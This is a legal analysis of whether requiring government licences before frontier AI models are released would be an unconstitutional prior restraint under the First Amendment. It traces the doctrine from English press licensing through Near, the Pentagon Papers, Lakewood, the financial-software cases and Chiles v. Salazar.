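# Government Licensing of Frontier AI Models Before Release and the First Amendment Rule Against Prior Restraint

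## Release licences and the rule against prior restraint

A release licence for a frontier AI model is a government approval that a developer must obtain before publishing the model or offering access to it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Supporters of licensing want an agency to check such models for serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, while refusing a licence can still keep them out of circulation. In the United States, a licensing requirement could conflict with the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or rules that stop speech before it occurs rather than punishing it afterwards. Whether a release licence would violate the rule against prior restraint depends largely on what the government licenses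 and how.

### What the government would license

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favours approval rules, considers licences for training a model, for publishing its weights and for opening it to users over the internet. Training is the long computation that produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up a working model together with its architecture. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download, run, alter and keep the model, and nobody can take the release back. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send prompts and receive answers, and the developer can cut off their access at any time. Of the three, an open-weight release looks most like ordinary publication. A licence to train applies before there is anything to publish.

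Under a licensing rule, a developer cannot release a model until an official approves it. People confuse several milder tools with licensing. In voluntary testing, a developer may let a government body examine a model but breaks no law by declining. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation works this way, and *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026), an opinion piece against licensing, argues that Congress should give the center more money instead of creating a permission requirement. A duty to notify requires the developer to tell the government about a model, perhaps with test results, but not to wait for an answer. A recall order, issued after release, requires the developer to withdraw the model or stop distributing it. Liability does not restrict release, but the developer must pay or stand trial if unlawful harm follows.

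### From English press licensing to *Near v. Minnesota*

American judges learned their distrust of licences from English history. Printing began in England in 1476, and the church was the first censor. In 1526 a church court summoned the printer Thomas Berthelet for printing a bishop's sermon in favour of burning heretical books. *The Neglected History of the Prior Restraint Doctrine* (Meyerson, 2001) reports that his offence was printing the sermon before the bishop could review it, and that nobody objected to its contents. Henry VIII extended licensing to all books in 1538. Eight years later he gave his licensers two days to decide on each book, because unlimited delay had already become a problem.

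The licensing system was fully developed by the Licensing Act of 1662. *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (Emerson, 1955) explains that printers had to register their presses, enter every work with the Stationers' Company, a government monopoly, and get a licence for it from a state or church official. The Act also limited the number of master printers to twenty and gave sweeping powers to search houses and shops. Parliament let the system lapse in 1695 for reasons that had little to do with free expression. The House of Commons complained of petty grievances, exactions and house searches, but according to the historian Macaulay it said "not a word" about whether unlicensed printing was a good thing. Prosecutions for seditious libel, the crime of criticising the government, then grew more frequent and more severe.

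The principle came afterwards, and by 1769 the English jurist William Blackstone had defined the liberty of the press as "laying no previous restraints upon publications". He added that anyone who published something criminal must take the consequences, so his definition fully protected publishers from licensing but gave them very little protection from prosecution. American courts later expanded the protection against punishment while keeping the protection against licensing. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park Dist* (2002), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court still described English press licensing as "the core abuse" at which the First Amendment was aimed.

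The modern rule dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota statute allowed officials to sue to shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In November 1927 the county attorney sued the publishers of *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly, after nine issues that accused the police chief of graft and other officials of letting a gangster run gambling and bootlegging. The state courts permanently barred the publishers from producing any newspaper that fit the statute's description. Violating the order would have been contempt of court, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or up to a year in jail.

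The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes judged the statute by its "operation and effect". A publisher could avoid suppression only by satisfying a judge that his charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives and for justifiable ends. Hughes called this "the essence of censorship". He reasoned that if a legislature could require such proof before a judge, it could also require it before an administrative officer, and that it would then be "but a step to a complete system of censorship". Officials who thought they had been libelled could still sue.

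This reasoning bears on AI licensing because the usual proposal has the same structure. In the approval schemes that Mark and Scher describe, a company must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before the regulator lets it go to market. If a model is speech, these schemes require a speaker to prove to an official that he should be allowed to speak.

Hughes allowed exceptions to the rule. He wrote that a government at war could prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports", and he also excepted obscenity and incitement to violence. Emerson thought the list had "not [been] carefully considered", and pointed out that Hughes never explained why obscene or seditious matter should get less protection than scandalous matter. The wartime exception has lasted best, though it had its first real test only in 1971, in *New York Times v. United States*, when the government failed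 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. By then the Court had adopted the formula that lawyers now quote first. As Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* records, any prior restraint comes to the Court "bearing a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", which the government has to overcome.

The narrow vote in *Near* does not help defenders of release licences. The four dissenters objected that a judge's order against a proven offender had little in common with the old licensing system, and they used the term "previous restraint" only for cases in which a publisher needs an executive official's approval in advance. A release licence fits that definition even better than it fits the facts of *Near*.

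*Near* also makes recall orders harder to defend. *The Saturday Press* had already published nine issues, and the prior restraint was the ban on future ones. An order to stop distributing a model would likewise restrict future distribution. Unlike the ban in *Near*, it would cover one known item. It would also be easier to defend if a court had first heard both sides, because, according to Justia, the later cases are directed mainly at restraints that take effect before a court has finally decided that the speech is unprotected.

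### Why advance permission is worse than later punishment

The rule against prior restraint bars a government from screening some speech before publication, even though it may punish that speech afterward. The reasons for the rule therefore have to lie in how screening works.

Much of the case against prior restraint concerns the censor's incentives. Emerson argued that a censor's job is to censor, that his career depends on his record, and that he hears more from people who want something suppressed than from the scattered public that would have gained from it. In *Thomas* the Court likewise expected a licensing body to "overestimate the dangers of controversial speech". Emerson admitted that nobody had properly studied the psychology of licensers, so this part of the argument rests on history and common experience. It carries over to AI fairly easily, though, because an official will have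 to answer for approving a model that later helps in an attack, but probably never for rejecting a harmless one.

Refusing a licence is also easier for the government than prosecuting. A prosecution takes time, money and staff, while a licenser can suppress a work "by a simple stroke of the pen" and leave the applicant to contest the decision. A licence requirement also covers all work in its field, whether innocent or dangerous, while a prosecutor looks only at work that has drawn a complaint.

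Licensing also causes delay, which hurts even applicants who succeed. Emerson had films in mind, where large sums were tied up while a board decided. Castro makes the same complaint about AI, noting that developers often measure a model's development cycle in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. An AI agency need not be that slow, but even a six-month wait could erase much of a frontier model's lead.

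Licensing also denies the speaker a trial over the content itself. To convict someone of publishing without a licence, a prosecutor need not show that the content was harmful or unlawful. Under the Maryland film law at issue in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), an exhibitor who bypassed the board of censors committed a crime even if the board would have approved the film. An official decides whether the content may be published, with no jury, no presumption of innocence and looser rules of evidence, and courts that review the decision tend to defer to the agency's expertise. According to Emerson, the framers of the First Amendment put great weight on juries as a check on such officials.

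All these arguments assume that punishment afterwards is adequate. Mark and Scher doubt that it is for the most dangerous AI systems, where a response after the fact "may be too late". This concern is persuasive, especially for open weights, which courts cannot recall after release. The troopship exception rests on the same reasoning, since punishing an editor cannot undo the sinking of a ship. But this reasoning doesn't settle how much proof of danger the government needs before it may block a release.

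Some scholars doubt that the distinction between prior restraint and later punishment deserves its weight. Scordato (1989), in *Distinction Without a Difference*, argues that the usual justifications lack logical coherence. He would keep the term for literal restraints, such as the physical seizure of a speaker's medium, and judge injunctions and licences on their own terms. John Calvin Jeffries had already written in 1983 that the doctrine "no longer warrants use as an independent category". A threat of prison also silences people in advance, and by some accounts a general criminal law silences more of them than an order against one speaker. Meyerson replies that nobody can calculate whether a weak threat to many people suppresses more speech than a strong threat to a few. He adds that once the law allows punishment for some speech, procedure has to protect the rest. The sceptics are most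 persuasive on injunctions. The traditional objections to prior restraint hold up better against licensing, because the official sees everything and decides before anyone else can read it. The courts have not adopted Scordato's definition.

### Injunctions, licences and levels of scrutiny

A licence is an administrative prior restraint. It comes from an official or agency and binds everyone in the field before anyone has spoken. An injunction is issued by a judge against a named party, and usually concerns particular speech that someone has complained about.

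Writers disagree about whether licensing is easier to defend than a ban on publication. Schmidt (1986), in *Prior Restraint and Censorship*, calls a requirement of official approval "the least tolerable form" of regulating expression, and thinks the Supreme Court went further than history justified when it treated injunctions as harshly. Mark and Scher think a licence with clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court stands a better chance than an outright ban. Both views have support in the cases. The First Amendment most plainly forbids wholesale licensing of the press, but courts accept broadcast licences and parade permits within limits. Whether courts will accept a licensing scheme depends heavily on what the official may consider.

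A rule is content-based if it applies to speech because of what is said. Officials in Chattanooga, Tennessee, refused to let the rock musical *Hair* play at a city-run theatre because they thought the show was obscene, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Southeastern Promotions, Ltd. v. Conrad*. In *Southeastern Promotions, Ltd. v. Conrad* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the refusal was a prior restraint because it was based on the officials' judgment of the show's content, and that it lacked the necessary safeguards.

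A rule is content-neutral if it applies for reasons unrelated to what the speaker says. Chicago required a permit for any park event of more than fifty people, whether a picnic or a political rally. Campaigners for legal marijuana challenged the ordinance in *Thomas* and lost. The city could refuse a permit on thirteen grounds, none of which had to do with "what a speaker might say".

Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A state ban on cannabis imagery in public service announcements, an example from Mark and Scher, would have to pass this test, and few laws do. Content-neutral laws, such as a ban on all televised public service announcements after ten at night, face intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher describe intermediate scrutiny as requiring a substantial relation to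 an important interest, which is the wording used in equal-protection cases. In speech cases, judges ask whether the law serves a significant interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, and whether it leaves speakers other good ways to reach their audience.

### Why aircraft and drugs are different

The government already licenses many dangerous things without any of this. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a new medicine from laboratory research through clinical trials to review and later monitoring. A refusal in either case stops a machine or a chemical, and no one's message goes unheard because of it. (Rules about what a company may *say* about its drug are another matter, and do raise speech questions.)

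Advocates of AI licensing like to compare it to aviation and drug regulation. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, used the FDA to explain a possible requirement that advanced AI be "proven safe" before release. Castro objects that drugs are physical interventions in human bodies, while models are "information products" closer to software or publishing. The law is less settled than he suggests, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech. But he is right that the comparison assumes an answer to the constitutional question of whether a model is legally more like a drug or a book. Congress can still learn from the aviation and drug agencies how to organise a safety review.

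A court faced with a challenge to a release licence would work through roughly these questions:

1. Has Congress given the agency power to require the licence?
2. Does the licence restrain speech, or only a product or activity that involves software?
3. If it restrains speech, does it do so in advance, and through an official's licence or a judge's order?
4. Do refusals depend on what the model can express, so that strict scrutiny applies, or on something unrelated to content?
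5. Do definite standards bind the official, or does the official have unbridled discretion?
6. If refusals depend on content, does the scheme keep the restraint brief, secure a prompt court decision and make the government sue and prove its case?
7. Has the government shown that the danger is real and that a narrower rule would not deal with it?

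## Does the licence restrain speech at all?

If a release licence restrains only a product, the rule against prior restraint doesn't apply, and the government needs little more than a valid statute and fair procedures. No court can settle the question for all of AI at once, because licences to train a model, publish its weights or offer hosted access restrict different activities. The licences also affect different people. Developers may object that they cannot publish their work, users that they cannot write or program with the model, and readers that they cannot see its answers.

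### The *Lakewood* test

Many licensing laws affect speakers but have little to do with speech. A newspaper, for example, needs a building permit for a new printing plant. The leading test for distinguishing such laws from those that restrain speech comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988). Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor grant or refuse annual permits for coin-operated newspaper boxes on public property, on any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The *Plain Dealer* never applied for a permit. It brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written instead of the way an official has applied it, and won by four votes to three.

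Justice William Brennan wrote that a speaker may challenge a licensing law on its face only if the law has "a close enough nexus to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with expression" to create a real threat of censorship. He worried that speakers who need a licence may censor themselves to please the official, and that without written standards a court can hardly tell a legitimate refusal from one that punishes a speaker the official dislikes.

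Two features of the Lakewood ordinance together met the test. Publishers had to reapply every year, so the mayor could judge them by what they had already printed. The ordinance also specifically regulated newspaper circulation, which put an official in charge of reviewing expression. Brennan contrasted this with building permits, which are poorly suited to censorship. A city grants and refuses so many of them for ordinary reasons that a court can compare a suspicious refusal with other decisions. He also distinguished permits for soda machines, because any speech by a soda vendor is unrelated to the soda.

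Suppose Congress requires a licence to release any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. That threshold doesn't depend on what the model can say. It would cover a very large weather model as well as a chatbot, so the law somewhat resembles a building code. But a law written for frontier models would mostly cover general-purpose models that produce text, and their developers resemble newspapers more than soda vendors because words are a large part of what they sell. The same few companies would also have to apply to the agency again for every new model. An official annoyed by one model's political answers could delay the next model's licence. A developer who expected this might change the answers first, which is close to the self-censorship Brennan described.

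A capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do in tests, brings the law even closer to expression. Examiners test whether a model can help somebody build a weapon by asking it questions and reading the answers. They would see samples of the model's output, whereas Lakewood's mayor could only guess what next year's newspapers would print. Supporters can fairly reply that the agency would employ biologists and security engineers to look for a few specific dangers, and would have no interest in the model's opinions. That reply is important to whether the agency has too much discretion, but it does less to show that the law is unrelated to expression. A court would probably hear a facial challenge to either version.

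Licensing the company instead of each model would not avoid the problem. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court's lead opinion allowed a facial challenge to the city's licensing of sexually oriented businesses. A permit for large data centres would be easier to defend because it is similar in substance to a building permit. But a developer could still sue over a particular refusal if it had evidence that the agency was punishing it for speech.

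The *Lakewood* majority rejected the argument that a government with the power to ban an activity may take the milder step of licensing it. Government lawyers may still argue this way about dangerous models, saying that if Congress could ban their open-weight release altogether, it can license it. Brennan pointed to two cases about sound trucks, the vans that broadcast messages through loudspeakers. In 1948 the Court struck down a rule that required the police chief's permission to use one, and seven months later it let a city ban them completely. Unlike a ban that applies to everyone, a licence lets an official choose who speaks. Brennan also treated the newspaper's activity as circulating newspapers and refused to describe it as placing metal boxes on pavements. Congress would have similar trouble describing an open-weight release as the transfer of a large file, if the file carries something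 the First Amendment protects.

### Newsletters, trading software and automatic commands

The licensing cases closest to software that produces words come from financial regulation, where advisers must register with a federal agency before doing business. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a man kept publishing investment newsletters after the Securities and Exchange Commission had revoked his registration. The U.S. Supreme Court majority avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute to cover people who give advice tailored to a particular client, but not publishers who sell disinterested commentary to the general public on a regular schedule.

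Justice Byron White thought the Court had to address the First Amendment, and his concurring opinion has had more influence on later software cases. In his view, the government may license someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment for that client. Without that personal connection, he reasoned, a licence requirement regulates publishing. White added that Congress could not get around this by declaring editorial writers to be fiduciaries for their readers and then forbidding unlicensed ones to publish. By the same logic, a statute that declares every AI model to be a "product" would not settle whether it is one for constitutional purposes.

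In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), Ricardo Urbina, a federal trial judge in Washington, applied White's test to software. Four publishers of books, newsletters, websites and trading programs sued because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, wanted them to register as trading advisers. One of them, Robert Miner, sold a program that took market prices and a few settings from the user and returned an analysis, sometimes with buy and sell signals. The program did not collect information about the user's savings or appetite for risk, gave the same result to anyone who entered the same numbers, and could not place a trade.

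Urbina held that the CFTC was regulating speech, not a profession, and that the registration requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The CFTC could turn away an applicant who seemed to have the "potential" to disregard the law, so it was blocking publications out of fear that some might mislead. Five readers of the publications had joined the suit as plaintiffs, a useful precedent for people who want to read a model's output. The decision has limited authority because it remains the ruling of a single trial judge, since a U.S. Department of Justice brief lists the appeal as dismissed in March 2000.

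The government did better the following year in a federal appeals court in New York. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (Judge Sack, 2000) concerned a program called Recurrence, which watched the price of Swiss franc futures and flashed "buy" or "sell". The advertisements told customers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing", and those who did lost substantial sums. The court held that the signals were not protected speech because the customer was supposed to act as "an automaton", which made Recurrence no different from a program that sent its orders electronically to the market. The CFTC could therefore require the seller to register.

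*Vartuli* is narrower than it sounds. The result depended on how the company had marketed its program, Recurrence. Sack accepted that some buyers probably used the program as a source of information, and that its messages to them might well have been protected. He also warned that officers, doctors and religious leaders all give instructions, and that courts should look carefully before denying such instructions protection. Most importantly for licensing, the court narrowed the trial judge's injunction because it barred the company from distributing Recurrence without registering, even as an academic commentary on the markets, which could be a prior restraint on protected speech. One of the three judges declined to join the constitutional parts of the opinion.

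A hosted chatbot falls between Miner's program and a personal adviser. Someone who types in his age, debts and savings will get an answer fitted to those details, which starts to resemble the work of White's adviser, who takes a client's affairs in hand. But the agency would license the model before it had any users, when the developer would know no more about its future users than Miner knew about his customers. Most users also read the answer and then decide what to do, so *Taucher* is a better match than *Vartuli*.

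The government has a stronger case with a coding agent, a system that writes programs and can also run them. The agent's commands often go straight to a machine without anyone reading them first, whereas a Recurrence customer still had to call his broker. But the agent also explains its code and writes text that people do read. One model often serves as both chatbot and agent, so a licence for the model covers both uses, and the appeals court sent the *Vartuli* injunction back to the trial judge because of that kind of overreach. A licence for connecting a model to tools that act without human review would follow the line Judge Sack drew much more closely.

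A weights file is harder to classify, because nobody can read it. But neither judge cared whether customers could read the program on the disk. Urbina protected Miner's software because of the analysis it gave its users, and Sack denied protection to Recurrence because its users were meant to obey it. Sack noted that Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* is protected speech whether it reaches the reader on paper or on a screen. On this approach, whether the weights are protected depends on whether the model's output is.

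### Licensed professionals after *Chiles v. Salazar*

Because chatbots give personal advice, the government might defend a release licence by comparing it to the licences that states require of doctors, lawyers and counsellors. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 31, 2026) makes that comparison less useful. Colorado forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, argued that the law restricted her speech. Two lower courts had treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and asked only whether it was rational. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1.

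Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law, as applied to Chiles, regulated speech according to viewpoint, and that calling her words a "treatment" did not turn them into conduct. He added that a law regulating content cannot escape searching review "just because it mostly regulates non-expressive conduct" (*Conversion Therapy Bans, as Applied to Talk Therapy, Regulate Speech*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Defenders of a release licence would like to argue that their law mostly regulates conduct because it targets dangerous capabilities and affects words only incidentally. After *Chiles*, a court will look at how the law affects the party before it, so the same licence could be valid for a model that steers robots and invalid for a chatbot.

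Commentators expect the ruling to affect other laws. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that it could significantly limit professional-speech defences in cases about medical regulation. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, calls the ruling "a direct warning" to states whose AI bills require or prohibit particular outputs.

The ruling is less damaging to a licence that takes no side in any debate. Colorado let counsellors support a young person's gender transition but forbade them to discourage it, whereas an agency that refuses to license a model because it gives good instructions for making nerve agents is not favouring one opinion over another. *Chiles* also left the counselling licence in place, and according to the official summary of the opinion, licensing laws "have traditionally addressed qualifications". But that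 distinction can count against a release licence, because the agency would examine the model the developer wants to release, while a licensing board examines the counsellor and doesn't approve her sessions in advance.

The Court also preserved its rule that the government may restrict speech integrally related to unlawful conduct. The government could invoke this rule to defend a law against models that help terrorists, but the Court looked for a close causal connection to some separate unlawful act, and a model awaiting approval hasn't yet helped anyone commit one. A court might accept the connection for a model built and sold for making weapons, but much less readily for a general-purpose model with one dangerous skill among thousands of harmless ones.

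### Who is speaking when a model answers?

The Supreme Court has not applied these principles to AI models, and writers disagree about nearly every part of them. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not the weights. Engineers write the algorithms in languages such as Python, read each other's code and teach the methods in graduate courses, whereas nobody discusses trillions of weights individually. They compare the weights to the structural parts of a skyscraper, which serve a function, and to the machine-readable code that the encryption cases of the 1990s did not protect. Mark and Scher admit that critics could call a language model's function and expression inseparable, since its function is to produce language.

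A requirement to get a licence before training a model would not stop anyone from publishing or discussing a training algorithm. It would only stop a company from running one on a very large scale without a licence. The point about algorithms therefore helps developers less than it may appear to. Drafters can remove most of the remaining doubt by exempting research papers and training code from the scheme.

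Illegibility can't be the whole reason for leaving model weights unprotected. A film on a disc is also a long string of numbers that no viewer can read, and a law requiring a licence to sell the disc would plainly restrain speech. The better reason is that it is hard to say what message a developer sends by publishing weights. A disc holds a particular film that its makers chose, but a model holds no fixed text and can produce sentences that nobody at the company has ever considered.

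In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, Özden argues that the weights of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models are an expressive work. He wrote the paper as a law student in 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic writes a long document about how Claude should behave, which it calls a constitution, and uses it in training. Özden reasons that writing the document is ordinary speech and that training on it involves a series of human judgments, so the resulting weights are expressive too. He relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites against her beliefs.

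Özden himself points out that both sides in *303 Creative* had agreed that the websites were expressive, so the Court never had to say what makes a work expressive. Under his theory, a developer would have a good claim against an agency that refused a licence because it disliked a model's values, but a much weaker one against an agency concerned with the model's skill in virology, because that skill doesn't express anyone's message. Özden also regards the compute-threshold proposals that Anthropic has supported as content-neutral.

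The argument is simpler for users. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's output as human speech produced with a tool. They concede that a painter controls her brush far better than a user controls a model, and that this control may shrink as models act more independently. They still doubt that a court would deny protection just because the tool is unpredictable. If they are right, it doesn't matter much whether the tool is speech. A printing press isn't speech either, but *Lakewood* treats a law requiring the licensing of printers as the classic example of a censorship statute.

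The legal scholar Peter Salib disagrees, arguing in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no one with First Amendment rights is speaking when a chatbot answers. He reasons that the model has no rights, the developer never thought of the particular words, and the user did not write the reply. Mark and Scher also doubt that courts will give a model rights of its own. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court protected the speech of corporations because they are associations of people, and a language model is not one.

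Salib's account is most convincing when a user types one line and gets back an essay, and less convincing when the user drafts a speech, has the model revise it ten times and delivers it as his own. Requiring a licence before release would restrain both uses, and the agency has no way to separate them in advance.

The First Amendment may protect AI outputs even if they have no speaker. Corbin Barthold, in a 2026 paper for TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues that AI outputs are information and that the public has a constitutional right to receive them. The Supreme Court has protected an American's right to receive foreign political propaganda, even though its authors abroad may have had no First Amendment rights. Mark and Scher call the reader's interest perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting outputs, but they object that the sound of a tree falling in a forest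 does not become speech because someone hears it. The propaganda had human authors who meant something by it, so the case doesn't quite cover text that no person composed.

An early court ruling partly supports each side. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed a mother to proceed with her lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her teenage son's suicide. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The suit sought damages for past harm, so she had no reason to consider a licence. Her ruling also does not bind other judges.

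The claims therefore differ in strength from one licence to another:

| Licence for | Developer's claim | User's claim | Reader's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weak, unless the agency objects to the values that the developer trains into the model | Very weak, because there is no model to use yet | Very weak, because there is no output yet |
| Open-weight release | Disputed, and better if publishing weights counts as circulating what the model can produce | Fairly strong, because the user cannot run or alter the model | Fairly strong, but less direct, because someone must run the model first |
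| Hosted access | Uncertain as a claim about its own speech, stronger when it relies on its users' rights | Fairly strong | Strong if a right to receive information does not require a human author |

### If only outputs, or only weights, are speech

A court could protect outputs but not weights, as Mark and Scher expect. A licence for hosted access would then restrain speech directly, because no one could receive the model's outputs until the agency approved it. The First Amendment would probably limit licensing of open-weight releases too. People publish weights so that others can run them and get outputs, and the reasoning about newspaper boxes in *Lakewood* applies to the means of circulation as well as to what is circulated. The government could reply that weights also have uses that involve no reader, such as controlling machinery, but this would support a narrower licence for those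 uses.

If a court protected weights but not outputs, perhaps because it accepted Özden's view of training, an agency could license hosted services fairly freely, because the developer of a hosted model never publishes the weights. The agency would face the prior restraint rule when it tried to control an open-weight release. A court would notice that safety concerns favour the opposite arrangement, because an open-weight release is the only kind that nobody can undo.

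The government avoids the rule entirely only if a court protects neither. Even then, a developer would have some protection. Sack noted that the seller of Recurrence, though it was not speaking, could still invoke the Due Process Clause, which guards against arbitrary treatment by the government. The agency also could not use the licence to punish the developer for its public statements, which are speech whether or not the model is.

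Anyone drafting a release licence should assume that at least a model's outputs count as speech. The users' argument is strong, the financial cases mostly support it except for automatic systems, and *Chiles* has made it harder to relabel speech as conduct. A licence to train is the most likely to avoid the First Amendment, because it applies to large computations before anyone has a model to use or read. It loses much of that advantage if the agency bases its decision on predictions of the finished model's outputs.

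## Which constitutional test applies?

Once a court finds that a release licence restrains speech, it has to decide how much the government must prove. It could demand proof that release would almost certainly cause disaster, as some justices did in the Pentagon Papers case. It could treat the agency like a film censorship board, which may review work in advance if it follows strict procedures. Or it could treat the licence like a permit for a large event in a park, which a city can defend much more easily. The choice depends mostly on the grounds for refusing a licence, and one statute may contain several kinds.

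### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered a study of how the United States had become involved in Vietnam. It ran to forty-seven volumes, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion on the New York Times Co*, a U.S. government account of the case. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department economist who had lost faith in the war, copied the study. In June 1971 *The New York Times* and then *The Washington Post* began publishing parts of it.

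The government asked the courts to stop the *Times* and the *Post* from publishing. No statute authorised such an order, so the government argued that the president's powers over foreign affairs and the armed forces entitled him to an injunction whenever he could convince a judge that disclosure threatened "grave and irreparable" injury to the public. Judge Murray Gurfein stopped the *Times* temporarily but refused a longer injunction. He found that publishing "these historical documents" would not seriously breach national security, according to the encyclopedia entry *New York Times Co. v. United States*. An appeals court told him to reconsider, while the courts in Washington sided with the *Post*.

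The Supreme Court heard argument in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) on June 26 and ruled six to three for the newspapers four days later. Its unsigned opinion, three short paragraphs long, repeated the heavy presumption against prior restraints and agreed with the judges who had found that the government had not overcome it. The opinion did not explain what would have been enough. All six justices in the majority also wrote separately, and lawyers have had to look for a standard in those opinions.

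The usual source of the test for prior restraints is Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case. Stewart was convinced that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice Byron White, who joined him, was confident that publication would do substantial damage but still thought the government had not shown enough to stop it.

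Justice William Brennan was stricter. He would have refused even a temporary order without proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like danger to a troopship already at sea. He objected that the government had argued throughout only that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm. He described the exception as one for wartime, but allowed that it might extend in peacetime to information that would set off a nuclear war. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment allowed no such orders.

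An agency would find Stewart's standard very hard to meet for an AI model. Tests can show that a model gives an examiner useful help, but a criminal would still have to obtain the model, decide to attack and succeed. Harm that depends on all those steps is hardly direct or certain. A biological attack would probably take months of laboratory work, so the harm would not be immediate, although it could easily be irreparable. A cyberattack could begin within hours of a release, but victims can often repair the damage. Safety researchers also normally say that these dangers "could" or "might" happen, which is the kind of language Brennan objected to.

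### What an Act of Congress would change

White and Justice Thurgood Marshall gave great weight to the lack of an authorising statute. White found the government's case insufficient "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". He didn't want judges to develop a power to stop publications without legislation based on Congress's own investigations and findings. Marshall thought the basic question was whether the Court or Congress makes law. In 1917, after declaring war on Germany, Congress rejected a proposal to let the president ban the publication of defence information. Marshall objected that the executive was now asking judges for a power that Congress had refused to give it.

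Marshall's objection applies equally to any attempt to control model releases without legislation. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the Trump administration's control of releases in 2026 as a "de facto AI model licensing system". It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to judicial review. Such a law would meet Marshall's objection but would not necessarily satisfy the First Amendment.

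The votes in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case leave it unclear whether the newspapers would have won if Congress had authorised the injunctions. Black, Douglas and Brennan would very probably have ruled for the newspapers even then, because they thought the First Amendment itself barred the injunctions. The three dissenters were willing to keep the restraints in place for longer even without a statute, so the result would have depended on Stewart, White and Marshall. Stewart wrote that if Congress passed a specific law authorising such suits, the courts would still have to decide whether the law was constitutional. White left the question open.

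An Act of Congress requiring release licences would probably strengthen the government's evidence more than it would ease the legal standard the government must meet. The First Amendment restricts Congress by name, and the Court struck down a statute in *Near*. But courts would give more weight to findings Congress made after holding hearings and reviewing test results than to an official's prediction. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge granted a rare injunction against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, relying on a statute as well as on the size of the danger.

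### Why film-board procedures are not enough

The heavy presumption against prior restraints applies to agency licensing as well as court orders, so defenders of licensing can't avoid it by replying that the Pentagon Papers case concerned a court order against newspapers, or that the Court has tolerated some licensing by agencies. The Pentagon Papers decision applied the presumption to "any system" of prior restraints, a phrase taken from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which no judge had issued an injunction. But *Freedman* showed governments another way to overcome the presumption. It struck down Maryland's film law for its inadequate procedures without forbidding film licensing as such. A state could still make exhibitors submit their films if it adopted what lawyers now call the Freedman safeguards: a brief restraint, a prompt court decision, and a duty on the government to sue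 and prove its case.

Short deadlines and easy access to a court don't guarantee that an AI agency would be lawful. In a footnote to his Pentagon Papers opinion, Brennan, who had also written the *Freedman* opinion, explained that the film cases rested on the proposition that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. A board could hold a film back briefly to find out whether it was obscene, but could suppress it permanently only if it was. Everyone agreed that the First Amendment protected the Pentagon Papers, so Brennan considered the film cases "not in point".

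A content-based licensing scheme therefore needs the safeguards, but they are not enough to make it valid. They determine who must go to court, how quickly, and who carries the burden of proof, but not what the government has to prove. Even if an agency decided every application within two weeks, filed its own lawsuits and accepted the full burden of proof, it would still have to show a judge that it had legal grounds to suppress the material. A film board could argue that the film was obscene, but a model licensor would need grounds of its own.

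Few of the recognised categories of unprotected speech would apply to frontier models. Obscenity might apply to an image generator built to produce it. Incitement covers speech that is intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action, which hardly describes the release of a general-purpose model. Weapons instructions have no category of their own. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to serve a violent crime or knows that the pupil plans one. Before release, there is no pupil whose plans the developer could know, and a developer applying for a safety licence is unlikely to intend a violent crime. Even Mark and Scher accept that bioweapon instructions would still be speech.

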